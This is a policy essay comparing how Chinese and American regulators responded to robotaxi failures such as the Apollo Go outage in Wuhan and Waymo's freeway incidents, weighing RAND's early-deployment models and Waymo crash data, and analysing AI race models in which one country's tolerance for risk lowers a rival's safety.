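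Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped on 1 April, though it is unclear whether the company or the city decided to stop it. On 14 April three national ministries told local governments to inspect their driverless programmes and strengthen supervision, according to gov.cn's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). The government also stopped issuing new permits that month. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities.

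Companies with permits kept operating elsewhere, and some grew. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai's fleet reached more than 1,700 cars by 24 May, about 250 (roughly 17%) more than two months earlier. The freeze was in force for several of those weeks. Perhaps Pony.ai already had approval for the cars, or officials applied the freeze less strictly than Bloomberg's sources described. On 25 May, the city of Shenzhen passed looser rules for driverless cars, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

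The national review ended in late June, and cities gradually began issuing permits again in July, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. One of the first permits went to Momenta in Shenzhen. It covered only tests, and other cities still had to carry out their own safety assessments, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026).

Apollo Go resumed service in three outlying districts of Wuhan at the start of August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that people in one of these districts could order a car but waited a long time without getting one. On 18 August Apollo Go changed the risk notice in its app. The new notice describes the technology as still under test, lists network failures and cyberattacks among the known risks, and treats anyone who orders a ride as accepting them. This consent covers only passengers,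 not the people who drove into stationary robotaxis.

On 4 August the industry ministry announced China's first mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and independent testers must check it on closed courses, on public roads and in simulation (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). The final draft also required a car that loses contact with remote staff to handle the situation by itself (凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). That clause addresses the likely cause of the Wuhan failure.

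The outage did not prompt the standard, because the ministry had already published a draft in February. The consultation on it closed on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements*. At most, the outage led officials to toughen the final version or finish it sooner. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, also presents the August draft of the traffic law as a result of the outage. This overstates the connection, since China's police ministry had proposed provisions on autonomous driving in 2021.

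### Waymo grows under investigation

American regulators have investigated Waymo repeatedly while its service kept growing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into reports that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, which American law forbids because children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children board and leave buses. Waymo declined, and Texas law gave the city no power to make it comply.

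In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars, which consisted of a software update it had already installed by mid-November. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that update, so on 9 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Such a query can lead to another recall, but it does not take cars off the road in the meantime. NHTSA also did not stop the service after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo's monthly rides in California rose by half in the year to September.

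The closest American parallel to Wuhan occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco and Waymo's cars stalled across the city. Waymo halted the service that evening and resumed it the next day, and no agency suspended its permits. What officials knew about the cause explains part of the contrast with Wuhan. The trigger in San Francisco was obvious and lay outside the company, and Waymo explained within days how its software had contributed. In Wuhan, a hundred cars stopped without a known cause, which gave officials better reason to keep them parked. But that can hardly explain why companies with different software could not get new permits in other cities.

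California has nevertheless acted quickly to restrict Waymo on freeways. Waymo halted freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from all California freeways from 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo proves that its cars can handle such situations, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Nobody was hurt in either incident, so American officials do not always wait for an injury before acting. The order still allows Waymo to use ordinary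 streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

The US federal government has mostly made demands. In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to meetings. The letter did not restrict any company's service.

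A week later, Morrison announced plans for the first federal requirements on how driverless cars behave, with tests to measure their performance. Officials hope to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The same agency has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive, and it may drop the mirror requirement too. Together, the plans would give carmakers more freedom in design while adding limits on how their cars may drive.

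### An enthusiastic public and a broad freeze

Chinese people are far more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are, yet China's government froze new driverless-car permits nationwide after a failure in which the police reported no injuries. American authorities have restricted one company at a time, even after a death. Public enthusiasm does not guarantee that regulators will be lenient after a failure. This counts against the argument that tolerant publics give countries a head start, because a head start is less useful if one company's failure can halt every company's expansion.

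But the freeze, though broad, was fairly mild. Most Chinese robotaxis kept running, regulators resumed issuing new permits after about three months, and Pony.ai's fleet kept growing. In California, Cruise lost its whole driverless business. Neither system is clearly more tolerant, since a Chinese company is more likely to suffer for a rival's mistake, while an American company may be in more danger from its own.

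Defenders of the argument can reply that the freeze had little to do with what the public would accept, because one-party governments fear disorder more than deaths. Some Chinese cases fit this. In December 2025, a robotaxi from the company Hello struck two people in Zhuzhou and trapped one underneath. Authorities suspended the company's local service, which had not returned when the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu recorded the case, but there was no national freeze. The government did halt permits nationwide after the Wuhan incident, although the police reported no injuries. It had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. The Star reports that it did so to calm the public.

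Safety can also explain much of this record. Hello's trial was small and local, and one car hitting two people need not indicate a fault in other fleets. But a lost connection that disables a hundred cars could recur wherever cars depend on a central system. Large numbers of deaths can also lead to a similar freeze. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011 and killed 40 people, the Chinese government suspended approvals of new railway projects, ordered safety checks and slowed trains down. American officials care about disorder too, since Morrison's letter was about driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency services.

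Even if the reply is right, the argument still fails. In that case, the Chinese public may have been willing to tolerate the Wuhan failure, but its tolerance didn't determine the government's response. The government would have acted out of its own fear of unrest, and a few thousand angry taxi drivers could matter more to it than millions of contented passengers.

### What the public learns after an accident

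Censorship may also explain why the Chinese public remains enthusiastic, since people can't react to failures they never hear about. After the Wenzhou collision, censors told Chinese news organisations not to investigate the causes, although many journalists and internet users defied them.

Police issued a statement about the Wuhan outage within hours, videos spread online, and the state-owned China Daily covered the story on 3 April (Cheng (2026), in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*). The public has learned much less about the cause and the government's response. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but it had not done so by early September, according to FintecDaily. The official account of the ministries' meeting mentions inspections but not a freeze on permits, which Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources.

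Companies in a democracy may also hold back damaging facts, as Cruise did. But in that case officials obtained the full video, announced why they were suspending the company's permits and later fined it. NHTSA also publishes the crash reports it has required from driverless-car companies since 2021, so outsiders can compare a company's statements with its record. China has no equivalent public database.

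Secrecy about accidents makes Chinese opinion polls weaker evidence of risk tolerance, because people need some idea of a risk's size to tolerate it. If accidents are more common than the public realises, its enthusiasm comes partly from underestimating the danger and could collapse after a disaster too large to conceal.

### Opinion before and after accidents

The clearest before-and-after figures come from the American Automobile Association, which regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In late 2017, 63% said yes. In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, 73% did. Each survey covered about 1,000 people, so chance would seldom produce a difference of more than four or five points. But a Tesla driver using driver assistance also died in California five days after Herzberg, so the rise cannot be attributed to Uber's crash alone.

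The following January, 71% still said they would be afraid. Waymo had nonetheless opened its paid service in Arizona the month before, so deployment expanded even as the public became less tolerant.

Cruise's crash had no visible effect on national opinion. The share of drivers who were afraid of driverless cars was 68% in January 2023 and 66% a year later, three months after the crash. The largest change in those years was a rise from 55% to 68% during 2022, when no driverless car caused a comparable scandal. Opinion evidently changes for other reasons as well, perhaps including news about driver assistance.

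Polls by GrowSF, a local advocacy group, found that support for robotaxis in San Francisco grew from less than half of voters shortly before the Cruise crash to about two thirds in 2025. By then Cruise no longer operated there, and many residents had ridden with Waymo. An accident may do little lasting damage to public support if regulators remove the company responsible and people have good experiences with another one. However, GrowSF campaigns for particular policies, and two polls cannot show whether support grew because Cruise left or because people had ridden with Waymo.

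No comparable survey appears to exist for Wuhan. The outage on 31 March came near the end of the 2026 Ipsos poll, which closed on 3 April. Even if Ipsos separated the answers from before and after the outage, they would concern AI in general, and its online panel probably included few people from Wuhan. It is therefore unknown whether the Chinese public stayed enthusiastic about robotaxis after the outage or had become more wary by the time the government restored permits.

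### The cases compared

The number of people hurt is a poor predictor of how widely officials restricted driverless cars. They suspended nothing after the Xiaomi crash, the deadliest case, and imposed the broadest freeze after an outage with no reported injuries. Officials seem to have given more weight to whether a human was supposed to be in charge, whether the fault could affect other fleets and whether they trusted the company.

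| Case | What failed | Who was hurt | Who could act, and how soon they did | Reach of the limit | Return to service | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Software did not predict a pedestrian's path; safety driver looked away | One person died | Governor, after 8 days | One company in Arizona; Uber stopped elsewhere itself | Pittsburgh after 9 months; never in Arizona | None in Arizona |
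| Toyota, Tokyo, 2021 | Bus moved off and hit a pedestrian at a crossing | One person, lightly | Toyota and the authorities; Toyota stopped the next day | One service | 5 days after the collision | None; Japan permitted driverless services in a 2022 law |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Car pulled over with a woman underneath | One person, seriously | State agencies, after 22 days | One company in California; Cruise stopped elsewhere itself | Never without a driver | 2024 law on police notices, after wider complaints |
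| Xiaomi, Anhui, 2025 | Driver took over too late near roadworks | Three people died | National ministries, after 18 days | New duties for all carmakers; no suspension | Sales never stopped | Driver-assistance standard from January 2027 |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Cars passed stopped buses | No reported injuries | NHTSA; inquiry in October 2025, recall query in November 2026 | One company's recall; no suspension | Service never stopped | Federal driving requirements planned after several kinds of mishap |
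| Waymo, California freeways, 2026 | Cars entered construction zones | No reported injuries in November | State motor vehicle department, 6 days after the first November incident | One company, on freeways | No date set | None yet |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | About 100 cars stopped in traffic | Nobody, according to police | City and national government; city service stopped the next day, ministries acted after 14 days | One company in Wuhan; new permits nationwide | Permits from July; outer districts in August | Safety standard from July 2027, already in draft before the outage |

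## Whether early deployment gives a lasting advantage

A tolerant public can give a country a lasting lead only if early use improves driverless cars and rivals struggle to catch up. People who expect this to happen argue that cars in service run into situations their developers never thought of, and that the developers use the recordings to improve the software. Better software then attracts passengers at home and helps companies get permits abroad, which brings in more recordings. On this view, companies in a cautious country have less data to learn from and fall further behind.

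An early failure can stop the cycle in which cars improve through use. It did so permanently for Cruise and for some months for Apollo Go in Wuhan. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), an article from the American research organisation RAND, raises the possibility that cars not yet as safe as human drivers could improve so fast in use that they save more lives in the long run, but also that an inevitable crash could turn the public against them.

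### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simulation that puts numbers on this choice. It estimates how many people die on the roads each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions: how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades. The model does not predict any of these. In simplified form, the calculation for one year is

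*lives saved* = *D* × *s* × *g*

Here *D* is the number of people who would die if humans did all the driving, *s* is the share of travel in driverless cars, and *g* is the fraction by which those cars cut the death rate.

In *The Enemy of Good*, also from 2017, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare three policies for the United States. The government could allow driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 sets of assumptions, the 10% policy nearly always saved more lives in the short term, and waiting never saved more in the long term. In some cases waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

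| | Deploy at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of travel is driverless | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In these examples, early deployment produces a nearly perfect car five years sooner, because the software learns from driving. The other fifteen years of delay would lead to more deaths even if developers learned nothing from public use. Any car safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day on the road, so waiting can match early deployment only if something makes up for the lost years. Kalra and Groves found that the cars would have to improve rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

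The inputs do not include the chance of a backlash, but a user could simulate one by slowing the spread of the cars. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt". Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's conclusion that a middle ground might save the most lives, because people expect more of machines. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait but omits this qualification. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

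The simulation covers one country, so it cannot show that early deployment puts that country ahead of others. Its learning assumption may favour a country that waits. In RAND's example, a second country could ban the cars until 2035 and then buy American ones that were already nearly perfect. It would lose the lives the cars could have saved before then, but would not have to do the learning itself.

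### Why a policy that saves lives can lose support

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly the American total when RAND did this work. Driverless cars do 10% of the driving and are 20% safer than human drivers. If every mile is equally dangerous and people travel no more than before, then

40,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 800 lives saved

40,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 3,200 deaths in crashes involving automated travel

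Total deaths fall by 2%, to 39,200. Few people would notice, since RAND's figures show that American road deaths rose by about 5% between 2015 and 2016. The 800 survivors don't know that they would have died. The 3,200 deaths come to almost nine a day, and each leaves a family that can blame a company.

Some of the 3,200 would have lived if a human had been driving, because machines make different mistakes. A bereaved family can be right that the policy killed their child, even though it saved 800 other people. In other cases the driverless car did little or nothing to cause the death. In Dallas in August 2026, a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That death would count among the 3,200, and Waymo's name was in the headline.

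The number of deaths for each life saved is (1 − *g*) ÷ *g*, whatever share of travel is automated. If automated cars are 20% safer, there are four deaths for each life saved. At 50% there is one, and at 80% there is one for every four lives saved. A car that is 80% safer has a safety factor of 5, close to what survey respondents in China and South Korea required. Their demand looks less unreasonable if they expect politicians and newspapers to react to visible deaths.

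A backlash can also lead to more deaths than early deployment prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that launching a year early saves 800 people but risks a scandal that keeps the cars off the road for five later years, when they would have been 80% safer and saved 3,200 people a year. The scandal would lead to 16,000 deaths, so launching early would save lives on average only if the chance of such a scandal were below 800 ÷ 16,000, or 5%. The best time to deploy therefore depends on how the public would react to a scandal as well as on how safe the cars are.

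### What robotaxi records show about learning

Waymo's record can help check whether driverless cars need widespread use to become much safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites Waymo researchers' analysis of the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied a longer period in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo also publishes its own running totals.

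| Driverless miles | Reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | Waymo researchers, cited by Jang |
| About 50 million (2021–2024) | 81% | IIHS |
| About 170 million (to December 2025) | 82% | Waymo |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 82% | Waymo |

The methods differ and the totals overlap, but the first 7.1 million miles make up less than 3% of the latest total, so the later figures mostly describe later driving. By this measure, Waymo's cars were already about 80% safer after those 7.1 million miles, which the fleet now drives in two weeks. This is close to the rapid improvement without widespread use that Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

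Waymo learned from public roads, but largely in tests with a human ready to take over. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020. In effect, Waymo waited until its cars were much safer than human drivers, although no law required it to. A country hosting such a company needed a public that would accept supervised tests, which requires less risk tolerance than accepting driverless cars that are barely safer than human drivers.

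Since then, Waymo may have used what it learned to drive in new places rather than to reduce crashes per mile. It has added airports and new cities, and an unchanged crash rate on harder routes would be an improvement. Serious injuries may also have become rarer. The estimated reduction in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, compared with human drivers, rose from 92% to 95% in the first half of 2026. By the end of that period, Waymo's cars had been in about three such crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 58.

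Waymo's cars still sometimes stop in the wrong place, despite having driven more. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made errors, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, one entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, a rule that excludes this one.

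The evidence that driverless cars are safer is stronger than the evidence on how much safer they are. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and that this explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

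IIHS found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, on a small sample, Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, one of its best results in any city. Its injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but its estimate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how researchers estimate the human crash rate.

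Streetsblog also considers the average human driver too low a bar. Insurance claims allow a comparison with a higher bar, drivers of the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

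Nobody can yet say whether the cars prevent deaths at these rates. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths a year is a rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove *m* miles at that rate would have no deaths with probability e^(−1.25*m*/100 million). This probability falls to 5% at about 240 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths would need to drive at least that far to show that it is safer than average. Waymo would need to drive further, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an earlier RAND finding that such proof can take hundreds of billions of miles.

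### Whether the first to start still lead

Waymo was the first company to open a driverless taxi service to the public, and it still leads in published rides. But among other early starters, Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, no longer exists. In China, Apollo Go, also an early starter, had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Wuhan outage then set it back while Pony.ai's fleet grew. Waymo also had more money than most of its rivals, so its lead is weak evidence that starting early gives a lasting advantage.

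Data alone has not produced a lead either. Tesla collects recordings from customers' cars using driver assistance. These cars drive many more miles than Waymo's fleet, but Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate.

That comparison is probably too harsh. Electrek, the news site behind the estimate, later found that most of Tesla's crashes were not the software's fault. Companies also report minor bumps that human drivers do not. IIHS judged only 22% of the crashes that companies reported from 2021 to 2024 serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three crashes would remain, or one every 260,000 miles. The national average for vehicles in police records is about one every 300,000 miles.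 Tesla may therefore be no worse than human drivers, but nothing suggests that it matches Waymo. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the company's robotaxi crashes have since grown faster than its robotaxi mileage.

Places that gave early permission have gained even less from it than the companies that received it. Singapore hosted the first public trial of self-driving taxis in August 2016, run by the American start-up nuTonomy with safety drivers. Ten years later Singapore has a small robotaxi service, and some of its cars are supplied by WeRide, a Chinese company founded in 2017. Waymo carried its first paying passengers in Arizona but remained a Californian company. Germany passed one of the first national laws on self-driving vehicles, but its services are still mostly pilots.

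### Whether experience travels

Experience from early deployment seems to carry over between American cities. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where the road layout and traffic differ from those in its older cities. But none of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. A robotaxi also depends on precise data on where it may drive. In March 2026, according to a passenger, construction led a Waymo in Miami to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly and blocked a freeway entrance for 45 minutes.

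Evidence from other countries is much thinner. Chinese companies have won permits in the Gulf and Europe, as the argument for early deployment predicts. China publishes no crash data, so it is unknown whether these companies' cars are as safe abroad as at home. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about driverless cars having problems in public.

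A company with a long record at home must still prove itself abroad, as Apollo Go's supervised tests in London show. European data rules also make it harder for a company to send driving recordings back to its home country, which weakens the feedback from places where it has most to learn.

### What a late adopter can buy

A late adopter of autonomous vehicles can't download a good driving system for free. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

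A country that adopts late can invite a foreign company that has already developed the technology, as the United Arab Emirates did. It avoids many early accidents and can choose between suppliers, but any profits go mostly abroad, and it may depend on a foreign company for part of its transport. The United States and China have blocked much of this trade with each other, so neither can count on buying the other's mature product.

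Delaying driverless cars has led to few extra deaths so far. Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year. Average American drivers would kill two or three people over that distance, so even perfect cars could save no more lives than that at the present scale. Delay will lead to more deaths as fleets grow, and a country that still refuses the cars once they could do a tenth of its driving would miss the chance to save many more people.

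### AI models

The case for a lasting lead is weaker for AI models. A company can copy a model onto new computers in hours, without building depots or mapping streets. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run it. Late starters can also catch up quickly, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 did in July 2026.

People in a cautious country can use a foreign model over the internet on the day it comes out, unless their government or the developer blocks it. The developer can therefore learn from users all over the world, even if the public in its own country is nervous. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can't learn from passengers until at least one government allows its cars on the streets.

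Mistakes are harder to undo when a developer releases a model's weights than when a company deploys robotaxis. California took Waymo off its freeways within days, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This makes releasing weights early riskier, but it doesn't make the lead last longer.

A lead in AI could still last if a company used its best model to build the next one faster than rivals could copy it. But the company could do this without releasing the model, so it would not need a public that tolerates more risk.

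## How one country's tolerance can lower another country's safety

Governments and companies may cut safety to gain an early lead, even if it would not last, because they act on what they expect to win. Researchers study this pressure with race models.

### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

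A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where the enmity *e* is how much it loses because the rival won. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The follower reasons as follows:

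1. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, it must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ.
2. It then succeeds with probability *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
4. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *es* > Δ.

The highest safety the leader can hold without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore

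*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, the leader can keep its safety at 0.5. The follower would get 0.2 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.3) or stays behind (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. The world still faces a 50% chance of disaster because of the threat that the follower might build, even though it never does in this example.

A wider gap in capability or less enmity between teams makes the race safer. More competitors make it more dangerous, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. Knowing each other's progress can also add danger, because a team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions sharply. If two teams with an enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 0.9, the formulas in the paper give a 55% chance of disaster when neither team knows either capability and 70% when both teams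 know both.

### An extension with different national tolerances

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, points out that it assumes a disaster affects all competitors equally. The following extension, which is not part of the published model, drops that assumption. Let a disaster cost the follower *d*, where winning is still worth 1. A public that tolerates less risk has a higher *d*. The follower's payoffs become

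overtaking: (*s* − Δ) − (1 − *s* + Δ)*d*

staying behind: *s*(1 − *e*) − (1 − *s*)*d*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *es* − Δ(1 + *d*). The follower overtakes if this is positive, so the leader can hold

*s* = Δ(1 + *d*) ÷ *e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the result for an enmity of 0.6.

| Cost of a disaster to the follower (*d*) | Leader's safety with a gap of 0.3 | Leader's safety with a gap of 0.05 |
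|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

With a gap of 0.3, the leader can keep its safety at 0.75 if the follower counts disaster as a loss (*d*) of 0.5. If the follower's public minds disaster less and *d* falls to 0, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.5, which doubles the chance of disaster from 25% to 50%. In a very close race, the follower's tolerance makes little difference because the leader can keep almost no safety anyway.

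The leader's own view of disaster does not appear in the formula. Any leader in this model prefers more safety as long as it still wins, so it goes up to the limit the follower sets. A cautious public in the leading country cannot raise that limit by demanding more precautions, because if its government agreed, the follower would overtake it and build a less safe system.

In the extension, a tolerant country lowers its rival's safety when it is behind but close. This partly reverses the popular argument, in which the tolerant country pulls ahead and cautious ones cut safety to catch up. If the tolerant country were ahead, the cautious follower's *d* would set the limit, and the leader would have room for more safety. But it would use that room only if lost speed were the sole drawback of precautions. Real precautions also cost money, and a government whose public tolerates accidents might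 prefer to save it.

The leader's public does matter if the leader can withdraw. A follower without a competitor would have no reason to skimp on safety, so it would make its system completely safe, and the former leader would get 1 − *e* = 0.4. Staying in the race at a safety of 0.5 is worth 0.5 minus half the leader's loss from a disaster, so a country that counted that loss as more than 0.2 would do better to leave. But it would have to trust that the follower had no other rival and would build safely.

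The extension also assumes that both sides know the gap, the enmity and each other's tolerance, that each side chooses only once, and that governments act on what their publics will accept. The last assumption is doubtful, since China froze new robotaxi permits even though its public is among the most enthusiastic in the world.

Mistaken risk perception can have the same effect as tolerance. Suppose *d* is 0 and the follower believes the chance of a disaster is only a fraction *p* of its true value. Repeating the steps above gives a limit of Δ ÷ *e* − (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. If the follower underestimates the danger by a tenth (*p* = 0.9), the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.39. Correcting the follower's mistake would make both countries safer, but better information would not change a follower that understood the danger and accepted it. Enthusiasm about benefits also lowers *d*, because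 *d* is measured against the prize. A public that expects a great deal from AI, as the Chinese public seems to, can therefore push a rival towards less safety even if that public fears disaster as much as others do.

The race itself may also create tolerance for risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, that is a rise in *e* rather than a fall in *d*. An outside observer would find the two hard to tell apart, because in both cases a government takes a risk it used to refuse.

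In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), helping the more cautious side can also backfire. In several examples, one player believes disasters are twice as damaging as the other does. Subsidising the worried player makes the other cut corners on safety to keep up, and the worried player may not be able to make up for the lost safety. Subsidising the less worried player can work better because it relieves the pressure on the side most willing to take risks. The result is less general if only the winner can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

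### An experiment with paid participants

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Of these, 44% were South African and 11% Polish, and their average age was 28.5.

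Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

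Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The difference between the 10% group and each of the others was small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant. It may also reflect who took part, because the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

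The rules help explain why the higher maximum risk deterred so few people. Even in the most dangerous version of the game, the sensible response to a safe opponent was to make one unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe get 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a safe opponent wins by half a step and faces only a 10% risk, for an average of about 99 units. A player who always chooses unsafe against the same opponent can expect only about 12.

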